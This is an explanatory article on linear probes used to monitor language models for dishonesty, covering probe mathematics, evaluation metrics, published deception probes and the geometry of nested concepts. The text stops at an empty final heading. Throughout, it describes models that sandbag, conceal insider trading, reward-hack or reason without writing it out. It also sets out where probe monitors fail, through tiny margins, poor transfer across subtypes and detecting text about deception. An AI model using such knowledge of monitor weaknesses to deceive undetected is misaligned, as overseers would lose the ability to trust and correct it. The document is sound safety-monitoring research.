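# How the geometry of hierarchical concepts limits linear probes for safety monitoring

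## What a linear probe measures and why dishonesty is a nested concept

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a neural network and returns one score. Researchers attach probes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, to flag traits that are hard to see in the text itself. Dishonesty is one such trait, since a competent lie reads much like the truth. An overseer can't count on the model's written reasoning either. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and treats this as a reason to speed up work on monitors that look inside the model.

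Dishonesty is also a nested concept, a broad category with subtypes such as white lies, forged citations and withheld warnings. A linear probe uses a single direction to detect all of them. Whether one direction is enough depends on how the model arranges the broad concept and its subtypes in activation space.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 unlabeled numbers.

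A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant and d the number of entries. The probe flags the token if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights define the probe's direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Differences at right angles to this direction don't change the score. With w = (2, 1) and b = 0, the activations (3, 1) and (2, 3) both score 7, so the probe cannot tell them apart, however much the difference affects what the model does.

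A response contains many tokens, so a monitor has to combine their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard linear probe as one that averages the scores of all tokens. The paper also explains that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model reading every conversation could double that cost.

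### Two ways to find the direction

Both common methods start from labeled examples of honest and dishonest text. The first, difference of means, subtracts the average of the honest examples' activations from the average of the dishonest ones'. If the examples come in matched pairs, whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out.

Logistic regression, the other method, turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose the honest and dishonest averages differ by 2 in each of two entries, but the first entry also varies widely between examples for unrelated reasons. The difference of means weights both entries equally, while logistic regression gives more weight to the second because it varies less.

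That makes it better at sorting examples, but not necessarily at describing what drives the model. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, which pushes its behaviour one way. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence, the pattern reversed. So it is risky to speak of "the" direction for a trait without saying which method produced it and for what purpose.

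### AUROC and the false positive rate

Evaluating a detector for monitoring takes two numbers. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a random dishonest example scores above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. If four dishonest responses score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the dishonest response scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85.

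The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 5, the monitor catches three of the four dishonest responses and wrongly flags one honest response in five, a rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only two of the four dishonest responses.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still be a poor monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, replayed recordings of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations for falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive recordings at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. In *The Geometry of Lies*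 (2026), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of 139 lies but flagged none of them, because every lie scored below the benchmark's threshold. A probe built the same way at an earlier layer had an AUROC of 0.109, which means that honest answers scored higher than lies about nine times in ten.

Even a small false positive rate matters because most traffic is harmless. If a service produces a million harmless responses daily, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate will raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

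### An example monitor

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Much of the later work on deception probes starts from this one. It uses logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and its training data are very simple.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter takes a plain fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply under two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person. The reply is identical word for word, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the instruction. The experimenter also discards the last five tokens, so the probe uses only the activations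 from "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false. This leaves the probe to detect something like an intention to deceive.

The tests were much harder than the training. In one, the model conceals insider trading; in another, it sandbags, deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation; in others, it plays a character with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues give the AUROCs on such tests as above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception.

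That is an impressive result for such a simple probe, but the 1% is how often it fires on unrelated chat. Apollo Research found that the probe fires far less on such chat than on text from its deception scenarios, and concluded that it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. It may therefore fire on more than 1% of honest replies in situations that tempt the model to deceive. The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and on some honest replies for no apparent reason.

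Another reason for caution is that Apollo Research gave GPT-4o only the text of the same transcripts, and it did about as well as the best probes. So the deception in these tests was mostly visible in the text, while probes are mainly useful for detecting deception that the text doesn't reveal.

Such a probe depends more on its training data than on its mathematics. Apollo Research trained a second probe on role-play scenarios, and it separated honest from deceptive responses well but could not tell deceptive responses from unrelated ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluates both probes alongside several others, identifies the composition of the training data as the biggest difference between them.

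### Monitors in use

Probes have since been used in commercial products, though not always to detect dishonesty. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Those probes screen user input for cyberattack requests. When choosing a threshold, the researchers count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

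In tests, the plain linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a signal that sits in a few of them. Newer probes that pick out the highest-scoring stretch of text did much better. The best system ran a probe first and passed only the uncertain cases, fewer than one in ten, to a language model.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming the measure that its training rewards. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Anthropic now bases some production monitors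 on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The tree of dishonesty

A monitor for dishonesty should catch several kinds of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as any output that systematically creates or sustains false beliefs in its audience, and divides it by mechanism into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. The table adds two subtypes that safety researchers often discuss. Its example replies, about a supplement that failed its clinical trials, are invented.

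| Subtype | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Asserts something false | "Trials show that it relieves anxiety." |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant truth | Recommends a dose and never mentions the trials |
| Pragmatic distortion | Says true things that mislead | "Thousands of people take it to stay calm." |
| Sycophantic agreement | Defers to the user's mistaken belief | "You're right, it does work." |
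| Sandbagging | Understates its own abilities | Tells an evaluator that it cannot interpret trial data |

These categories divide into finer subtypes. Natarajan and colleagues wrote training prompts for sixteen subtypes, including white lies, bluffs and forgeries, which fit under fabrication, and concealment, which fits under omission.

The last two rows of the table, however, don't fit a strict tree, because each subtype has two parents instead of one. A model can sandbag by falsely claiming that it lacks an ability, which is fabrication, or by keeping quiet about the ability, which is omission. Sycophantic agreement can be a false statement, or it can affirm the user's framing without asserting anything untrue. Shi and colleagues draw a grid, with mechanism along one side and the object of the deception (such as facts, sources or the model's own abilities) along the other. Putting mechanism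 at the top of a tree is a reasonable convention, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) uses the same three mechanisms to define the subtypes in a deception dataset. Someone who put the object at the top would get a different tree, and might find a different geometry in the same model.

Researchers also choose how broadly to define dishonesty. Shi and colleagues include hallucinated citations, which mislead readers even if the model has no intention to deceive. A probe trained to detect that intention wouldn't necessarily fire on these citations.

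Test data cover the tree unevenly. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. A pooled AUROC can therefore hide a detector's failure on a whole subtype, because it is the average of the subtypes' AUROCs, weighted by how many examples each contributes (assuming that all share the same honest examples). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with a pooled AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. It separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but barely separated spontaneous lies from them. Spontaneous lies made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses on the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 on the larger. A detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly and guessed on every spontaneous one would score about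 0.95 and 0.98 on the same data.

### Three readings of the linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a probe to work is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes as the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that this is "not one hypothesis but a family". The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes interpretations in terms of probing, intervention and the structure of the space. It helps to distinguish three claims when building a monitor.

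- **Reading out.** Some weighted sum of an activation's entries separates examples with the concept from examples without it.
- **Adding a vector.** Some vector, added to the activation, makes the concept more likely to appear in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as Pr(m = 1 | x + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | x), where m = 1 means that the concept is present, v is the vector and α is how much of it to add.
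- **Storing as one vector.** The model itself keeps the concept in a single direction, and an activation contains more or less of that direction as the concept is more or less present.

A successful probe shows only that a concept can be read from a model's activations. Bajwa and Poesio's results show that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for steering, and the inference from reading to storage is even weaker. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that encode deception by fitting a probe, deleting its direction from all the activations, fitting another probe to what was left, and repeating the process. They found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models. If deception were stored in one vector and nothing else in the data tracked it, the second probe should have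 failed. Some of the later probes may well have picked up things that merely accompany deception, so the number of directions is not a count of its subtypes. Still, these results mean that a good probe is weak evidence for a single stored vector.

A monitor only needs to read the concept of dishonesty from a model's activations, but it must do so even for kinds of dishonesty it was not trained on. Suppose that every dishonest activation has one component shared by all subtypes and another specific to its own subtype. A probe trained only on fabrications can use either component to get a high AUROC on new fabrications, but only the shared one would help it detect an omission. How well a probe works on subtypes outside its training data is called its transfer, and it can be poor. When Natarajan and colleagues used the Apollo recipe to train a probe on another model, Gemma 2 9B, the probe had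 an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure.

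## Deciding whether linear probes can express a tree of concepts at all

A linear probe can express any branch of any tree of concepts, however large the tree, using only two dimensions of activation space. This is a fact of geometry and needs no experiment. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the weakest of four things that one might want from a probe for a nested concept:

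- **Correct classification.** Every example of the concept scores above the threshold and everything else scores below it.
- **A useful margin.** The nearest examples lie well clear of the probe's boundary, so small variations don't carry them across.
- **Equal scores.** All members of the concept get the same score, whatever their subtype, and all non-members share another.
- **Clean steering.** Adding the vector for dishonesty to an activation makes the output more dishonest without changing which subtype of dishonesty it leans towards.

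A monitor must classify correctly, and it needs a margin because the lies it has to detect in use will differ from those in its training data. Equal scores for different kinds of lie would be convenient, because a threshold chosen on white lies would then also work for withheld warnings. Clean steering matters mostly to people who want to change the model's behaviour.

### When a flat boundary can separate two sets

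A probe's boundary is the set of points that score exactly at the threshold. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In higher dimensions it is still flat, and we call it a plane there too.

A linear probe can separate two finite sets of points with a plane exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of those points. For two points it is the segment between them, and for three it is a filled triangle.

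One half of the proof uses the fact that the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. If every dishonest example scores above the threshold, so does every point in the dishonest hull. Likewise, if every honest example scores below it, so does every point in the honest hull. A point in both hulls would have to score both above and below the threshold, so the hulls cannot overlap.

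For the other half, suppose the hulls don't meet. Take the closest pair of points, one in each hull. The plane halfway between them, at right angles to the segment that joins them, separates the hulls. If either hull reached this plane, a short step from its closest point towards the point on the plane would stay inside that hull and end nearer to the other one, so the pair would not have been the closest. This plane also has the largest possible margin, which is half the distance between the hulls.

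*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same criterion holds for single neurons in sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into simpler features. The neurons in the proof switch on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, as a probe does.

### Any tree fits in two dimensions

If we number the leaves of a concept tree in depth-first order, finishing one branch before starting the next, the leaves under any branch have consecutive numbers. We can then place leaf number t at the point (t, t²), so that the leaves lie along a parabola. Because a parabola always bends the same way, a single straight line can separate any consecutive run of leaves from the rest.

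To find the line for the leaves from a to b, start with an expression that is positive only between a − ½ and b + ½:

(t − a + ½)(b + ½ − t)

Multiplying this out gives a multiple of t, minus t², plus a constant. Since x = t and y = t², this is a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. For leaves 3 and 4, the result is 7x − y − 11.25.

The table applies this probe to an invented tree with eight leaves. Leaves 1 to 4 are dishonest and leaves 5 to 8 honest.

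| Leaf | Subtype | Branch | Point | Score for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White lies | Fabrication | (1, 1) | −5.25 |
| 2 | Forged citations | Fabrication | (2, 4) | −1.25 |
| 3 | Withheld warnings | Omission | (3, 9) | 0.75 |
| 4 | Concealed abilities | Omission | (4, 16) | 0.75 |
| 5 | Correct answers | Accurate statements | (5, 25) | −1.25 |
| 6 | Admitted mistakes | Accurate statements | (6, 36) | −5.25 |
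| 7 | Open refusals | Open non-answers | (7, 49) | −11.25 |
| 8 | Stated ignorance | Open non-answers | (8, 64) | −19.25 |

Only the two kinds of omission score above zero. The probe for dishonesty as a whole is simpler, since 4.5 − x is positive for leaves 1 to 4 and negative for the rest. The same method works for eight thousand leaves and trees whose branches divide unevenly.

### The margin is tiny

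The margin is much smaller than the score of 0.75, because it is a distance, found by dividing the score by the length of the weight vector. The vector (7, −1) has length √50, or about 7.07, so leaves 3 and 4 lie only 0.11 from the line. Changing the constant from −11.25 to −11 centres the line between the two sets and raises the margin to 0.14, the best any line can achieve. The leaves span 63 units, from (1, 1) to (8, 64), so even the best margin is about 0.2% of the spread.

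The problem is much worse in larger trees. In a tree with n leaves, isolating a single leaf near the far end gives a margin of about 1/(4n), while the spread grows like n². With 1,000 leaves, the margin is about one four-billionth of the spread.

Centring the leaves on zero and rescaling the axes improves the margin to about one part in two million, but it stays tiny however the leaves are arranged in the plane. Lines can separate each leaf from the rest only if the leaves are all corners of one convex polygon, and the corners of a polygon with a thousand sides barely stick out. More dimensions help, and the margins are far larger when each leaf has its own dimension, as in a simplex. The parabola shows what is possible, but there is no reason to expect a language model to store concepts that way.

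### Equal scores and clean steering take more room

When leaves are points on the parabola, a linear probe cannot give equal scores to all the leaves of a branch that has more than two, because points in the plane with the same score lie on a straight line, and a straight line meets a parabola at most twice.

Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, gives a simpler case. Four items sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the last two belong to the concept. A threshold of 2.5 separates them from the first two, but no function of the form ax + c takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 at those positions.

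Quigley also calculates the minimum number of dimensions needed for equal scores. The calculation uses a table with one row per concept, containing 1 for each member and 0 for each non-member, plus a row of ones. The minimum is the rank of this table (the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of others) minus one. For the eight-leaf tree, counting each leaf as a concept, the rank is 8, so equal scores on every branch require seven dimensions, while correct classification requires only two.

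Quigley then tested word vectors from GloVe, an older method that represents each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. These vectors had 300 numbers, or dimensions. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. None of the 171 categories had equal scores, even though 165 dimensions would have been enough. Vectors that Quigley trained directly on the category labels did reach equal scores once they had enough dimensions. Under certain assumptions, a theorem guarantees this property for the words a language model can output, but GloVe's ordinary training on text did not produce equal scores.

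Clean steering, by contrast, needs at least three dimensions for a tree with three levels, and one more for each further level. If a probe has weights w, adding α times a vector v to an activation changes the probe's score by α(w · v), so the score stays the same only if v is at right angles to w. In the eight-leaf tree, the vector for dishonesty must therefore be at right angles to both the weights that separate omission from fabrication and those that separate withheld warnings from concealed abilities. In a plane, this forces the two sets of weights to be parallel, so a vector that steers towards omission would also change the score for the finer distinction. Three dimensions are enough for this tree if its leaves sit at the eight corners of a cube.

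The condition relates one concept's vector to another concept's probe, and does not limit the angle between the two concepts' vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to an activation for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". These vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" without interference from "cat".

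Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions a model needs for linear probes to recover the strength of every feature to within a fixed error. If the model has m features, of which at most k are active in any one text, then a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and the true minimum is not much lower. The total number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions required. Nesting increases the number active at once if the model gives every level its own feature, because a white lie would then activate the features for fabrication and dishonesty as well as its own.

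### Why separability is weak evidence about a model

N points have 2^N possible labelings into two classes. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of these labelings a plane can separate. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that starts with planes through the origin.

Let C(N, d) be the number of separable labelings of N points in d dimensions, and add one more point. Some of the old labelings can be produced by a plane that passes exactly through the new point. A slight tilt puts the point on either side, so each of these labelings gives rise to two new ones. Every other labeling gives rise to one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are C(N, d − 1) labelings of the kind that double. Hence

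C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives a sum of binomial coefficients. A probe with a threshold has one extra degree of freedom, so for such probes the number of separable labelings is

2 × [ C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d) ]

where "N−1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things out of N − 1. Four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. Eight points have 58 out of 256, and the depth-first order works because it places every branch of the tree among those 58.

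With more dimensions, most labelings soon become separable. If N is no greater than d + 1, every labeling is separable. At N = 2(d + 1), exactly half are. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, so the halfway point is 16,386 examples. The share of labelings a probe could separate falls from about 99.9% at 16,000 examples to about one in a million at 17,000.

Most datasets of lies are much smaller than that. If someone labeled 8,000 sentences "honest" or "dishonest" by tossing a coin, a probe could still separate them perfectly. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the model distinguishes honesty from dishonesty.

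Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, with no special alignments such as three points on a line. Real activations may well have such alignments, but *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is still an upper limit for any arrangement of points, so alignments can only reduce the number of separable labelings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theory to data made up of low-dimensional pieces. The halfway point is then about twice the number of dimensions that the narrowest piece spans. If every piece spanned 500 dimensions, the halfway point would be about 1,000 examples, even in a model with 8,192 dimensions. Separating 5,000 examples would then be much less likely to happen by chance than Cover's original count suggests.

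Quigley's experiments include a direct check against random vectors. On a set of 532 nouns, GloVe separated all 76 properties tested, but so did random vectors of the same size. Cover's formula predicts as much, since 532 is below the halfway point of 602 for 300 dimensions. With 6,271 nouns from WordNet the results came apart: GloVe separated 159 of the 171 categories and random vectors 87. The random vectors managed no category with more than 63 members, whereas GloVe separated every category with up to 100. (Cover's count treats all labelings alike, and most of them split the points nearly in half. A small category is much easier to cut off.)

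Held-out examples, which the probe has not seen in training, are a better test. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images and text. On held-out activations, the probes were right 48 to 49% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Probes trained to detect whether the model had received an image were right at least 99% of the time. A probe can easily fit random labels in high dimensions, but the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as meaningful only when compared with a stated control, such as the same probe's accuracy on random labels.

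A probe can score perfectly on held-out examples without detecting the intended concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% held-out accuracy. The format of the tasks explained all of that accuracy, and the model's reasoning did not differ between the three.

### What breaks the guarantee

The parabola works because each leaf is a single point in a position that suits the tree. Neither condition has to hold in a real model, where three things can go wrong.

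Spread within a subtype can prevent a linear probe from separating a concept. White lies, for example, produce a cloud of activations instead of a single point, and a cloud has a larger convex hull. In the eight-leaf tree, the hull of the omissions is 0.28 from the hull of everything else. If each leaf becomes a disc of radius 0.15, the hulls overlap and no line can separate them, even though the discs are tiny compared with the distance between leaves 3 and 4, which is about 7.

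**Negatives between positives.** Suppose that a model's activations vary along a line according to how far its claims about itself exceed the truth, with boasting at one end, sandbagging at the other and honest self-reports in the middle. One probe can separate boasting from honesty, and another can separate sandbagging from honesty. But no single threshold can flag both without also flagging honest reports, because the honest reports lie between the two kinds of dishonesty, inside their convex hull. A second coordinate equal to the square of the first, as on the parabola, would solve the problem because both ends would then be higher than the middle.

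**Labels that depend on a combination.** A model that answers a yes-or-no question lies when its stated answer differs from the one it represents internally, so the label "lie" is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two answers. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the lies are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the honest answers are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (½, ½), so their convex hulls meet and no line separates them. Cover's count of 14 separable labelings out of 16 excludes two, which for the corners of a square are XOR and XOR with its labels swapped.

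XOR is no longer a problem for a linear probe if the model stores the product of the two factors, pq, as well as the factors themselves, p and q. With each factor equal to 0 or 1, the score p + q − 2pq is 1 for both lies and 0 for both honest answers, and it is linear in p, q and pq. Only an experiment can show whether the model computes this product.

Experiments in an online post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, suggest that models sometimes represent the XOR of two features linearly. The experimenter put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained the word "not". Linear probes on Llama-2-13B detected the XOR of the name and the presence of "not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. With only about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, the probes were expected to fit the training data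 perfectly, but they also worked on held-out statements. They stopped working when the experimenter shuffled the model's weights.

The effect may not be general. A commenter tried something similar on another model, using 100,000 product reviews. Probes for the two separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached 75% at most. A probe that detects whether either feature is present would also score 75%, because it is right in three of the four cases.

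Dishonesty also isn't strictly a tree. Shi and colleagues' grid of mechanisms and objects has too many overlapping groups for a single order of leaves, since even with three rows and three columns, no order keeps every row and every column together. Adding two dimensions fixes this, with one parabola for the mechanism and another for the object. Correct classification still needs only a few dimensions, as long as each cell of the grid stays close to a point.

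### Narrow concepts as intersections of half-spaces

A linear probe flags everything on one side of a plane, a region called a half-space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* proposes that models represent attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", as half-spaces, and concepts as intersections of them. A bird lies in the half-spaces for "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly". A bird of prey lies in all of these and in the half-space for "hunts". Each extra attribute shrinks the region, so a narrower concept's region always lies inside the broader concept's.

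The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by a set of objects and the attributes they all share. Any two concepts then have a meet (the broadest concept that falls under both) and a join (the narrowest concept that covers both), so the concepts form a lattice. Unlike a tree, a lattice lets a concept have two parents, which suits concepts such as sandbagging and sycophantic agreement.

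The paper proves that attribute directions with thresholds always give rise to a lattice. Any table of objects and attributes does, including one produced by random directions, so evidence about language models has to come from the experiments rather than the theorem.

The experiments used five sets of WordNet concepts: animals, plants, foods, events and cognition. The animal set has 7,342 concepts and 100 attributes. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and labeled which concepts had them. For each attribute, the paper fitted a direction to the last-layer activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and set the threshold halfway between the average scores of concepts with and without the attribute. It measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged concepts that have the attribute) and recall (the share of concepts with the attribute that are flagged).

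| Test | Animals, plants and foods | Events and cognition | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a concept have an attribute? | 78–83% | 70–75% | 45–50% |
| Does one concept fall under another? | 57–77% | 61–70% | 33–51% |

The attribute results fit the half-space picture fairly well, though many concepts fall on the wrong side. Dishonesty is more like events and cognition than animals, so the lower figures for those abstract concepts are the better guide to dishonesty. Larger models improved most on these concepts.

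The tests of meets and joins are less convincing. The method beat its baselines at ranking the correct answer for 200 pairs of concepts in each set. But its top answers for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include hound, puppy and terrier, none of which is a wolf, and those for "horse" and "zebra" include pony and stallion. The formula may be part of the problem, because it takes the lower of the two scores for each attribute. That favours the attributes the concepts share, whereas the paper defines a meet as having all the attributes of both.

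If the half-space picture is right, a monitor for a narrow concept may need to apply several thresholds at once. A white lie, for example, might be a response that is both false and kindly meant. Zhang and colleagues prove that some intersection of half-spaces isolates a finite set of examples exactly when no other example lies in the set's convex hull. This condition is easier to meet than the one for a single plane, because other examples can surround the set as long as none lies inside its hull. It can still fail for nested concepts. If some forged citations lie in the convex hull of the white lies, no intersection of half-spaces will separate the white lies from all other fabrications.

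A broad concept such as dishonesty is the union of its subtypes, and a union of half-spaces is generally not a half-space. Suppose that fabrication is the region where x is at least 1, and omission is the region where y is at least 1. A fabrication at (3, −3) and an omission at (−3, 3) have their midpoint at (0, 0), which is in neither region. If honest responses lie at that midpoint, no single linear probe can flag both examples without also flagging the honest responses. But if the fabrications are at (3, 0) and the omissions at (0, 3), a probe that adds x and y and flags anything above 1.5 separates both from honest responses at (0, 0).

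Formal concept analysis can avoid this difficulty because its joins keep only the attributes that the narrower concepts share. If fabrications and omissions share an attribute "dishonest", and the model represents that attribute as a half-space, then one probe covers both and may also cover subtypes missing from the training data. If they share no such attribute, the broad concept is only a union, and a monitor has to run a probe for each subtype and flag a response when any probe fires.

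## Testing whether general and specific concepts are orthogonal

A single probe can cover every kind of dishonesty if all the kinds share a component. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), provides the best-known evidence that language models build narrow concepts by adding to broader ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector orthogonal (at right angles) to it. Their measurements on two models fit the prediction well, but part of the fit comes from how they constructed the vectors, and meaningless categories produce it too.

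### Concepts as sets of words

The theory concerns the last step of a language model's work, the choice of the next token. The model has an activation x for the text so far and a fixed output vector g for every token in its vocabulary. It gives each token the score x · g, as a linear probe would, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(x · g) / (the sum of exp(x · g) over all tokens)

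The odds of one token against another therefore depend only on the difference between their scores.

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a set of tokens. "Mammal" contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", while "animal" contains these and "robin". One concept falls under another if its set lies inside the other's.

Under a strict definition of clean steering, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to an activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. For example, the odds of "dog" against "robin" must stay the same, and so must the odds of "oak" against "granite".

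All animal words therefore have the same score on the animal vector. Adding the animal vector v changes the log odds of "dog" against "robin" by v · (g_dog − g_robin), and this change must be zero. By the same argument, all other words share a lower score. Park and colleagues then move the origin so that the lower score is zero, and choose the vector's length so that each animal word's score equals the squared length. The length has to be fixed because the difference "mammal minus animal" depends on it.

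Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet this standard only approximately, with scores that scatter around the two values by much less than the gap between them.

### The causal inner product

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the scale of the axes. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if we double the first entry of each, the angle between them shrinks to about 53 degrees. We can't tell which scale is right from a language model's behaviour. If we doubled the first entry of every output vector and halved the first entry of every activation, all the scores would stay the same, so the model would produce exactly the same text. To make a claim about angles, we therefore need a reason to prefer one scale.

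Park and colleagues measure angles with the causal inner product, which they choose so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. For example, a writer can switch a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the directions for language and sex should be at right angles.

In practice, they estimate it by whitening the output vectors. They subtract the average output vector from each one and rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

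g = C^(−1/2) (γ − average γ)

Here γ is a token's original output vector and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the output vectors vary together. Applying the reverse rescaling to the activations keeps the model's predictions the same.

Activations and output vectors can now share one space. Adding a vector to an activation makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" if the vector points in the same direction as the output vector for "queen" minus the output vector for "king".

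### Why the extra piece is orthogonal

Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of mammals against other animals. What does change those odds is the mammal vector minus the animal vector, which raises the scores of mammals relative to those of other animals. If the animal vector had any component along this difference, adding it would change the odds too. It must therefore have none:

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

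The following invented example satisfies all the conditions. The animal vector is (2, 0) and the mammal vector is (2, 2), while "dog" is at (2, 2), "robin" at (2, −2) and "oak" at (0, 0).

| Word | Score on the animal vector | Score on the mammal vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 8 |
| robin | 4 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the squared lengths, 4 and 8, turns these scores into ones and zeros. The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (0, 2), which is orthogonal to (2, 0).

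The same reasoning applies to longer chains and to concepts at the same level. The step from "mammal" to "dog" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and the difference between "bird" and "mammal" is orthogonal to "animal". Park and colleagues also prove that the members of a natural category form a simplex.

The equation is equivalent to v_animal · v_mammal = v_animal · v_animal, which means that the mammal vector gets the same score on the animal vector as the animal vector does. So saying that a broad concept is orthogonal to the extra piece is the same as saying that its subtypes get equal scores. If dishonesty had this geometry, a dishonesty probe would give forged citations and withheld warnings the same average score.

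### The tests on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B

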